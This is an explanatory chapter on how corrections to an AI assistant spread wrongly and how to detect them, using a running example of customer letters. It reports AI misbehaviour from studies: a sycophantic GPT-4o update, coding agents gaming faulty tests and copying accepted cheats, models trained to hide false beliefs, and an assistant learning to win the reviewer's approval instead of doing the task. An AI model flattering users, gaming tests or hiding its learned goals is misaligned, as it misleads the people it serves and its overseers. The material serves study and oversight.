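An agent on a long task can turn one wrong step into many, because a mistake may put it in a situation that its training never covered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this for *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and the system errs in a share ε of the situations that the expert gets into. When the system acts by itself, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

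T² × ε

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because the model can first go wrong at any step and that mistake can ruin all the later ones. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. The actual number depends on what happens after a mistake.

| What happens after a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The system recovers at once | 1 |
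| It stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| It gets every later step wrong | 37 |
| It gets every later step wrong, and it always errs on the first step | 100 |

The first three rows assume a 1% chance of a new mistake at each step. In the last row, the system would do the other 99 steps correctly if it were still on the expert's path, so its average error on that path is also 1%. The last row is the worst case the bound allows.

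Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects corrections in the situations that the system itself gets into. The system first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the expert says what the right action would have been at each point. The system retrains on all the data so far, and the process repeats. For DAgger, the bound on extra mistakes is

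u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the system's successive versions encounter, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right afterwards. With u = 1, 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is one mistake plus the constant.

The comparison between 100 and 1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. Both numbers are upper bounds, and a 1% error rate is harder to reach in the situations that follow a mistake than in those the expert encounters. DAgger may also need roughly as many rounds of training as the task has steps. If even the expert couldn't recover from a wrong action, as may be the case after an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

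DAgger worked well in practice, though. In one experiment, a program learned to steer a video game kart by imitating a person. More laps by the person didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, a program trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the program had never seen what to do when right next to one.

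The letter assistant faces this problem if it reads its earlier letters before writing the next. Suppose it wrongly tells a customer that a double charge was her fault. It may then treat this as a fact in its next four letters. If the reviewer corrects only the first letter in each exchange, the corrections include no examples of admitting an earlier mistake and apologising. The reviewer should therefore also correct some later letters from exchanges that already contain a mistake.

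DAgger takes a lot of work because the expert has to give the right action for every recorded situation. Later methods let a person watch a robot and take over when necessary. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes one called MILE, which assumes that people step in when they expect their own action to be enough better than the robot's to justify the effort. MILE treats watching without stepping in as mild approval. That is reasonable only if the person is paying attention, as the reviewer was when reading the thirty-nine letters and leaving them unchanged.

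### Outputs that become training data

Companies often train new models on the outputs of older ones. In *self-training*, a model learns from labels that an earlier model produced, and some of those labels are wrong. The new model can be more accurate than the old one, but it can also repeat or amplify the old one's mistakes.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that the errors shrink under certain conditions. The main condition, *expansion*, applies to any small group of examples from one class, such as those with wrong labels. Adding all the group's close neighbours in that class, meaning examples that differ only slightly, must make the group at least c times as big, where c now stands for this growth factor. A group of wrongly labelled examples then always has many correctly labelled neighbours.

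The training must also push the new model to give close neighbours the same answer. It then can't reproduce the wrong labels without also getting many of the correct neighbours wrong, so it fits the labels better overall if it ignores the mistakes. The guarantee is

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where μ is an upper limit on the share of examples so close to another class that a slight change alters the right answer. The proof requires c to be greater than 3 and fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong. If c is 5, the old error is 10% and μ is negligible, the new error is at most 5%.

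A misgeneralized correction tends to violate the expansion condition because its errors cluster. An apology belongs in 1,800 of the letters about the company's own mistakes. If a tired reviewer deletes 200 of these apologies at random, most of the damaged letters still have close neighbours that are correct, and a new model trained on all the letters may learn to apologise in every case. If the 200 damaged letters are instead the ones about double charges, their closest neighbours are mostly each other, and the new model will probably learn the error as a rule, even though the share of wrong letters is 11% in both cases, well under a third. It might even extend the rule to similar letters, such as those about delayed refunds. Under the rule "never apologise", all 1,800 letters are wrong, so none of them has a correct neighbour.

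*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extends this theory to models that are only mostly consistent between neighbours, and to labels that cover only some of the data. It shows that the result also depends on what the new model can learn. For example, a crude rule might label film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A model that only weighs individual words can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. Those mistakes would be harder to copy for a model that works with the meaning of whole reviews.

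They tested the second kind of model on real film reviews. The label was whichever of the two words appeared more often. The table gives the new model's worst result from five training runs.

| Reviews that contain the words | Error of the crude rule | Error of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% |

The new model removed most of the errors on negative reviews and none on positive ones. The researchers also estimated higher expansion for the negative reviews (0.85 against 0.50, on a different scale from Wei and colleagues' c). This is one small experiment, but it suggests that self-training can remove errors from one part of a dataset and not from another. Lang and colleagues developed the theory to explain how a strong model can outperform the weaker one that labelled its data, which matters when people can't judge outputs themselves.

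Good neighbours can't help if the same flaw runs through most of the labels, as it did with the ungrounded clinical edits.

### When approval spreads the error

Approving a bad output can do as much damage as wrongly correcting a good one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

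The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment without published measurements, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the ratings.

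A thumbs-up doesn't record which situations it applies to. A user who gives one for encouragement about a job interview may not want the same encouragement about stopping her medication. In training, millions of such ratings can teach a model that agreement is good in general.

OpenAI's checks before the release also missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid more attention to them.

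One approved cheat can spread cheating among AI agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems, each with one faulty test that only a cheat could pass. Their instructions told them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

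Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it.

Vaid considers two explanations. The "accepted" label may work as permission, which would explain its strong effect. Even without any cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. The record also shows agents a method that works, and a rejection can withdraw permission without removing that method from the record, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats.

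Cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels, and one agent was set up to cheat. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

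Whether cheating carried over to a new task seemed to depend on what the agent remembered. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. These notes did much less damage than the permission notes that Liang and colleagues studied.

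Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a teammate's warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. In a different setup with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

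If several assistants share a folder of past letters, the reviewer shouldn't rely on marking a bad letter "rejected" and leaving it there. Removing the letter might work better, though Vaid leaves that question for future research.

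## Finding a correction that has spread wrongly

A reviewer has a good chance of noticing a correction that damages 1,800 letters, but a dozen bad letters among hundreds of good ones are much harder to find.

Small errors are also easy to miss in an editor like Miller and Myers's, which repeats a user's edit in every record. When the user selects some text in one record, the editor guesses what to select in the rest. She can correct a wrong guess, but only if she notices it. For example, if she selects one person's surname, the editor might select only "Hayes" in the record of someone called Hayes-Roth, and she could easily overlook that in a long list.

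### Highlighting what looks unusual

For such cases, Miller and Myers proposed an *outlier finder* in *Outlier Finding* (2001). It highlights the selections that differ most from the others, on the theory that unusual ones are likely to be errors. It describes each selection by features, such as whether it starts with a capital letter or comes just before a comma. The typical selection has the median value of every feature, which for a yes-or-no feature is simply the more common answer. The finder measures how far each selection is from the typical one, and a difference counts for more if the feature rarely varies:

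distance² = sum over all features of (difference from the median)² / (variance of the feature)

Suppose the editor has selected 100 surnames. Ninety-nine come just before a comma, but "Hayes" comes just before a hyphen. The variance of "just before a comma" is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so this one difference adds about 101 to the squared distance and makes "Hayes" stand out. If half the names are at the start of a line, the variance of that feature is 0.25, and a difference in it adds only 4.

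Highlights could also do harm if the only way to clear one is to give another example. A user might then change a selection that was already right, and the editor would learn a worse rule. If an assistant highlights letters, the reviewer should be able to dismiss a highlight without teaching the assistant anything.

The method assumes that most outputs are right and that the wrong ones look different. The first assumption fails under "never apologise", where three quarters of the changed letters are wrong, so the finder might highlight the good ones instead. The second fails when the finder has no feature for the difference. For example, if a customer paid late because the company's payment page was down, and nothing in the exchange mentions the page, the letter looks like any other letter about a late payment.

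### Comparing the old and new outputs

The reviewer should therefore start with a comparison that doesn't depend on either assumption. She has the old and new versions of the assistant draft the same letters, then looks at what changed. Counting the apologies in each set is enough to reveal a rule as broad as "never apologise".

Language models often write a different text each time, so some letters will change regardless of what she corrects. To measure this, she can have the old assistant draft every letter twice. If 150 letters gain or lose an apology between those two runs, she should expect roughly that many to change even if the correction did nothing.

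She should also look for changes unrelated to apologies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) describes a way to automate this. Two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot users. Another language model notes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar notes, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence about what one model does more than the other. A judge model then checks whether these sentences hold on 500 new prompts.

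They tried this on a model that had learned to give risky financial advice. The method correctly detected that the model gave harmful advice, although this applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. It also detected that the training had cut the average answer from 496 tokens to 68. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found that the newer one used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, a change that Google hadn't documented.

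But the method missed the trained behaviour in another model, which had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed this assumption, and the model never stated it. The choice of prompts therefore matters a lot, and the letter company should use its own customers' complaints as prompts instead of general chat.

OpenAI does something similar before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying past conversations with the new model in place of the old one and counting how often it misbehaves. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

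The exact rates are harder to predict. When OpenAI used public chats instead of its private logs, 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the true rate, a factor of about 11 in either direction. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-thousand problem, but the letter company couldn't use it to determine whether 12 letters were wrong or 100. But the company is better off than an outside researcher because it has the real complaints.

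### Comparing the models themselves

Comparing outputs can't reveal a change that doesn't affect them. If the company trained the correction into the assistant's weights, it can also compare the models from before and after that training more directly.

Before a model writes a token, it gives a score to every token it could write next. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores before and after training. For each token v and text x, they calculate

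Δ(v, x) = score after training − score before training

One suggested method is to record the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most after training at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, then count which tokens turn up most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else.

They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about what earns an AI a high score in training. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that a recipe scores better if it includes chocolate. Other beliefs came up only with other texts, such as Spanish texts, which produced words for colours that matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

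The method lists tokens that have become more likely, but training the letter assistant against apologies makes "sorry" less likely, so the company would have to list the tokens whose scores fell instead. Even then, "sorry" at the top of the list would fit all three rules from the opening section. The company could find out more by running the method separately on letters about double charges and letters about wrong addresses.

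Other tools compare models' internal features. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found internal directions that caused the trained behaviour in ten test models, and could use these directions to reduce that behaviour. The models were small (1 to 9 billion parameters), and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

Even when such a tool finds a new feature, the training may not have caused it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way to check. Researchers adjust the tool in stages, first on the old model with the new training data, then on the new model with the old data, and finally on the new model with the new data. If a feature appears only in the last stage, it probably comes from the training.

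### Testing cases just outside the scope

Kempf and colleagues' failure with the hidden assumption is a good reason to write test cases on purpose. The two letters that distinguished the reviewer's three rules are a start, but she needs more letters like these to find smaller errors.

A reviewer can test whether a correction has spread wrongly by writing pairs of complaints that differ in one fact. For example, the customer forgot to pay on time in one version, and paid late in the other because the invoice gave the wrong date. The assistant should apologise only in the second version. If it treats both the same way, it is probably responding to the subject of the letter instead of who was at fault.

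A language model can suggest other reasons why a late payment might be the company's fault, such as a broken payment page or a lost invoice. The reviewer doesn't have to think of them all herself, but the list will still be incomplete.

Some of the pairs should closely resemble the letters she edited. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could seem fine on ordinary questions and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembled its harmful training data.

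### Reviewing changes in groups

Reading 600 changed letters one by one takes a long time, and people get careless. Approving them all at once is no safer. Miller and Marshall, in *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, describe the same choice in text editors. They mention a newspaper article containing the word "eLabourated", apparently because someone had replaced "labor" with "Labour" everywhere.

In 2004, they tested a third option, in which the editor groups similar matches so that the user can replace a whole group at once. It groups two matches only if they share every feature, such as capitalisation and the type of word that comes next. Sixteen people did four tasks, two with the groups and two with an ordinary find-and-replace tool. The table gives the share of people whose first finished version contained an error, and the median time they took to get everything right.

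| Task | Errors, ordinary tool | Errors, groups | Time, ordinary tool | Time, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "M" to "Monday" in exam dates | 71% | 13% | 8:29 | 2:58 |
| Restore apostrophes and quotation marks | 25% | 38% | 4:27 | 10:05 |
| Remove an asterisk in some places only | 50% | 38% | 4:43 | 3:29 |
| Change "labor" to "labour" | 63% | 63% | 4:57 | 5:21 |

The groups significantly affected only speed and accuracy in the first task and speed in the second, where they slowed people down. In the first task, grouping turned 97 matches into 11 groups. In the second, people often had to read a whole sentence to decide which mark was missing, but the list showed only a snippet. The letter reviewer would have the same trouble if she saw the drafts without the complaints, because she couldn't tell who was at fault.

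People who tried early versions of the tool found it unhelpful when the editor described a group by its shared features. They preferred to see the members, and they opened every group to check for exceptions. This takes time, but it's sensible because a group is only safe to approve if everything in it is right. Suppose the 300 late-payment letters form one group, and 12 of them should have kept their apology. If the reviewer reads three at random, there's an 88% chance that she finds no mistakes and approves the whole group, including those 12. Grouping the letters by the reason for the delay would work better.

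Grouping outputs by the correction applied to them can also help people check corrections that a system has already spread. *Writing Reusable Code Feedback at Scale with Mixed-Initiative Program Synthesis* (Head, Glassman and colleagues, 2017) describes two tools for teachers of large programming classes. One learned repairs from students who had fixed their own programs, and grouped faulty programs by the repair that fixed them. Every repaired program passed all the tests, but nine teachers judged an average of 19% of the repairs poor.

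One exercise asked for the product of the first n terms of a sequence, and some students had left out the last term. The tool's repair added the last term but dropped the first. The first term was 1 in every test, so dropping it didn't change the result. A teacher who noticed this marked the whole group as poor. If she had seen the programs one at a time among hundreds of others, she would have had to notice the same mistake each time.

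In the other tool, a teacher repaired a student's program and added a comment. The tool then tried the same repair on other students' programs and, when the result passed the tests, suggested both the repair and the comment. Six teachers repaired a median of 10 programs from scratch and edited a median of 3 suggested repairs, and the tool spread their work to a median of 201 programs. The teachers accepted a median of 17 suggested repairs unchanged, so they can't have checked most of the 201.

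The comments spread less well than the repairs. One teacher wrote that "z" should start as a function, which made no sense to students who had no variable called "z". The tests stopped many bad repairs, but nothing similar checked whether a comment still applied. If the letter reviewer attaches a reason to her edit, the assistant should check that the reason is true of each letter it changes.

### Corrections that fit none of the rules

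Sometimes a correction spreads wrongly because the system cannot represent what the person meant. This happens with the reviewer who deletes apologies because of lawsuits, since the letters don't mention the lawsuits. It would help if the assistant could recognise such an edit and learn nothing from it until she explains it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm with this ability. People corrected the arm by pushing it while it carried a cup. Suppose the robot's model includes only the cup's distance from the table, and someone pushes the arm to turn the cup upright. The push also moves the cup up or down a little, so an ordinary learning algorithm infers that the person cares about the distance.

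Their robot asks how efficient the push was. If u is the actual push and u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows, then its confidence that it understands the correction is

β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who wants the cup upright spends most of the effort on a twist that does nothing for the distance, so β is low. The robot learns less from a correction when β is low.

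In a study with 12 people, this method brought the robot closer to the intended behaviour when the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's model (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, the method made no significant difference. The method therefore reduced the damage from corrections the model couldn't represent, without stopping the robot from learning from the others.

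It failed when a known feature happened to coincide with the intended one. In another test, people moved the robot's arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. In the same way, if every customer who is suing has also paid late, late payment will perfectly explain the edits to the letter assistant's work.

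Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as systems become able to learn more rules. A language model can think of some rule for almost any edit, so it can't rely on finding an edit that no rule explains. A better test might be to set one edit aside, work out a rule from the others and see whether the rule predicts that edit. If the assistant's rules repeatedly fail to predict the same edit, it should ask the reviewer what she knew that wasn't in the letter.

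### Drawing a random sample

All these methods depend on someone's guess about where the errors are. A reviewer who checks a random sample doesn't need to guess, and she can also use the sample to estimate how many errors she hasn't seen.

Suppose the assistant learned the rule she meant and changed 600 letters, but 12 of the changes are wrong because those customers couldn't open the payment page. She reads 100 of the 600 at random. She misses all 12 only if they are all among the 500 letters she doesn't read, and the probability of this is

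(500/600) × (499/599) × … × (489/589) ≈ 11%

If she finds no errors, she still can't conclude that there are none. A convenient approximation, the *rule of three*, puts the highest plausible error rate after n clean letters at 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100 letters this is 3%, or 18 of the 600. (The exact limit for a pile this small is 16.)

| Letters read | Chance of missing all 12 errors | Errors still plausible if she finds none |
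|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 36 |
| 100 | 11% | 18 |
| 200 | 0.7% | 9 |

She would have to read about 132 letters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. This assumes she recognises every bad letter she reads. If she recognises only 80% of them, her chance of finding none in 100 letters rises from 11% to about 18%.

An outlier finder could save her much of this work, but only if the 12 letters look unusual. If those customers complained about the payment page, the letters might all be among the 30 most unusual ones, and she would find them in half an hour. If they only asked why they had to pay a late fee, the letters could be near the bottom of the list, and reading the top 100 would be worse than reading 100 at random. She also can't estimate the overall error rate from the top of a ranked list. It probably makes sense to read some top-ranked letters and some random ones, and to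 use only the random ones for the estimate.

She should sample the unchanged letters too. Lawyers routinely run a similar check when they search huge document collections for a court case. Their software sets aside the documents it classifies as irrelevant, and in an *elusion test* the lawyers read a random sample of these to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

If the assistant learned the late-payment rule, 2,100 letters still contain an apology, and 300 of those apologies, or one in seven, are unwanted. Reading 20 of these letters at random gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one unwanted apology. She should draw only from letters that still contain an apology. If she drew from all 9,700 unchanged letters, she would need to read about 95 for the same chance, because most of them never contained one.

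Smaller gaps are harder to find. Under the rule she meant, 1,800 letters still apologise. If she reads 100 of them and finds nothing wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is again 3%, which is 54 of the 1,800 letters.

### Undoing or narrowing the rule

Her next step depends on how many of the changes were wrong. If the assistant learned "never apologise", she should undo the correction and start again. If 12 of 600 changes were wrong, it's better to keep the rule and add an exception for delays that the company caused.

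Miller and Marshall's editor had an undo button that restored the text and put the matches back on the list, so the user could decide about them again. The letter assistant needs a similar button. It should record which correction changed each letter, so she can get the old drafts back without searching for them.

A rule is easy to remove from a note, though the agent may need a record that the user withdrew it. Removing one from a model's weights is harder. The safest way is to go back to a copy of the model from before the correction, so the company has to keep one. This also removes any later corrections, which the company then has to train in again. If it trained each correction as a separate adapter, it can remove just the bad one.

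Training the model in the opposite direction is less reliable, because the old behaviour can survive in letters that resemble the original edit.

The bad letters may also have spread, so the company should remove them from any folder that assistants read and from the data for the next model. It can't take back letters it has already sent, but it can use the list of changed letters to see which customers to write to.

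Then she repeats the comparison. After she adds the exception, the apology should return in 12 letters and the other 588 should stay as they are. If 60 letters change, the exception is too broad. She should also draw a new random sample, because the assistant may have improved only on the hundred letters she has already read.

### Predicting what training will teach

Finding the problem before training would take less work. But reading the training data for anything suspicious can miss it, because harmless-looking data can teach a model unexpected things.

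*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which training data gave a model a hidden preference for pandas. Searching the data for keywords and related meanings found no risk. The paper's method averages the model's internal representation of the data and adds that average to the untrained model while it answers questions. This method predicted that the preference would appear in 23.2% of answers, but after training it appeared in 63.4%. The prediction was a useful warning, but it greatly underestimated the effect.

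Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested predictions on a much larger scale. They trained 17 models on combinations of 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A failure counted only if it became significantly more common and rose by more than it did after harmless training. The forecaster had to give the probability of each failure before seeing the trained model.

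The researchers scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a failure that appeared than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45, though they were weaker models.

A more structured method reached 0.80. An AI agent searches the dataset for bad patterns, and a language model rates how consistently they push towards the failure in question. A simple statistical model then combines four numbers:

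- this rating
- the highest such rating for any failure, as a measure of how broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour
- how often the failure appeared after training in other models
- how often the untrained model already shows it

Chen and colleagues also used these forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a set of ordinary chat data. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples.

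Predicting how one trait affects another seems difficult even for strong models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude forecast how training a model towards one tendency would change its other tendencies. Its forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.21 to 0.35. When models predicted the effects of training on themselves, they got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5.

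These forecasts cover 16 kinds of general failure, such as flattery, but not whether the assistant will stop apologising for double charges. To predict that, the letter company would need its own test questions and results from earlier corrections. For a single correction, it would probably be easier to train a trial copy of the assistant and run it on the paired complaints before any customer gets a letter.

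## When the reviewer cannot judge the outputs

Running a trial copy on paired complaints helps only if the reviewer knows which customer deserves an apology. She can tell when the complaint is about a late payment or a wrong address, but other letters require knowledge she doesn't have.

Suppose the assistant also drafts 1,000 letters to customers who missed the deadline for cancelling a contract and had to pay for another year. The reviewer thinks anyone who misses a deadline is at fault, so she wants none of these letters to apologise. But the contract requires the company to send a reminder first. In 100 cases it sent none, so the company was at fault and should apologise. A contract lawyer would know this, but the reviewer has never read the clause about reminders.

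### What the earlier remedies take for granted

The methods for choosing and checking corrections rest on four conditions:

- The reviewer recognises a right output when she sees one.
- Most outputs are right.
- Wrong outputs look different from right ones.
- The assistant learns the task, and not just what the reviewer will approve.

The reviewer can't recognise a right output in the 100 cases without a reminder. Suppose the assistant has learned her view and apologises to none of the 1,000 customers. If she reads 100 of the letters at random, about ten will be wrong, but she will approve them all. The rule of three would then give an error rate of at most 3%, although the true rate is 10%. Reading more letters would only make her more confident. A lawyer who read 30 random letters would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

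| Remedy | If the reviewer can't tell right from wrong |
|---|---|
| Questions that split the remaining rules | Her wrong answer eliminates the right rule |
| A random sample that she reads | She finds nothing wrong, whatever the error rate |
| A random sample that an expert reads | Still works, but costs more |
| An outlier finder | Can still highlight odd letters, but someone else has to judge them |
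| A comparison of old and new drafts | Still shows which letters changed and how many |
| An undo button and a record of changes | Still work once somebody finds the error |

She can also run some tests that don't require knowing the right answer. For example, she can change only the customer's name in a complaint. If the assistant apologises in only one of its two letters, she can tell without a lawyer's help that one of them must be wrong.

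Even when she can't judge the outputs, most of them may well be right, which makes her corrections less useful. Suppose a more capable assistant gets 98% of the 1,000 contract letters right, with its 20 mistakes scattered at random, while she would get 90% right. They will disagree about roughly 116 letters, and the assistant will be right about 98 of those. If she corrected every letter she disagreed with, about 84% of her corrections would be wrong, and learning from them would make the assistant worse.

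Training can also remove the signs a reviewer uses to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Suppose 80 of 1,000 drafts contain mistakes she notices and another 20 contain mistakes she doesn't. Training on her corrections might eliminate all 80. The assistant would then be much better, but she wouldn't notice any of its remaining errors.

Habits that merely accompany good work can spread in the same way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on small language models in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. An unrewarded trait became more common during training when it tended to accompany good actions, and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. So if the best drafts tend to quote the contract, the assistant may learn to quote it everywhere, including in letters where the quoted clause doesn't apply. A reviewer who has never read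 the contract might find those letters especially convincing.

### Whether a strong model copies its supervisor's mistakes

A reviewer's mistakes would matter less if a capable assistant could avoid learning them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this happens. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

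They first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it often got wrong. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. To see what the larger model could have achieved, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct answers. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

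If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the improvement depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging ethics or sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
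| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on the task's text without labels |

The confidence method had the largest effect. It lets the student disagree with a label when it is sure of its own answer. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse when the student wasn't much larger than the supervisor.

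These models are now outdated, and the percentages are weak evidence about a 2026 assistant. Still, the results were worst on the task most like the reviewer's, which was learning what people want from examples of their preferences.

Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain fine-tuning often copied some of their supervisors' errors too. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must share its mistakes in at least 10% of cases. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. A company could approximate this by having a lawyer label a small test set and stopping the training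 when the assistant's score on it starts to fall.

Larger student models copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that how much a student copies depends on how easy the errors are to imitate. A small model's mistakes may follow no pattern that a larger model can easily learn.

Later theory supports the worry about easy errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how well a student can do, and these depend mainly on the supervisor and on what the training rewards. The supervisor has to be accurate and also well *calibrated*, which means, for instance, that it's right in about 70% of the cases where it is 70% confident. The paper also warns against training for too long. For tasks where the model predicts a quantity, it proves that under certain assumptions

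student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

The student is therefore guaranteed to improve on its supervisor only to the extent that it disagrees with the supervisor's answers. As in self-training, the reviewer's random mistakes do less harm because the assistant can't easily reproduce them. But her rule that "anyone who misses a deadline is at fault" is simple enough for the assistant to match exactly, which would reduce both the disagreement and the guaranteed improvement to zero. The reviewer is also badly calibrated, because she is as sure about the 100 letters she gets wrong as about the others.

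Outside this artificial setup, models trained on edited hospital summaries also learned to add unsupported details, and some coding agents kept a simulated user's wrong code. This did little harm to the strongest coding agents, so capability seems to help.

Greater capability could also make the problem worse. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had probably never learned to predict what a small model would say, whereas future models will have learned a great deal about how people behave. Those models may therefore imitate a human supervisor more easily, including her mistakes. The experiment may also have been too easy in another way, because the students' original training data already contained human-level answers to many such tasks, and nobody can supply superhuman answers for future models to train on.

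### Learning the reviewer instead of the task

The assistant could learn either "write what is right" or "write what the reviewer will approve" from the same corrections. As long as she makes no mistakes, both rules fit all her corrections, so adding more can't distinguish them. The rules differ only on letters she would judge wrongly, such as those to customers who got no reminder.

If she labels one of those letters herself, she makes matters worse, because she deletes the apology. This mistake contradicts the rule "write what is right" and fits "write what the reviewer will approve", so it is evidence for the wrong rule.

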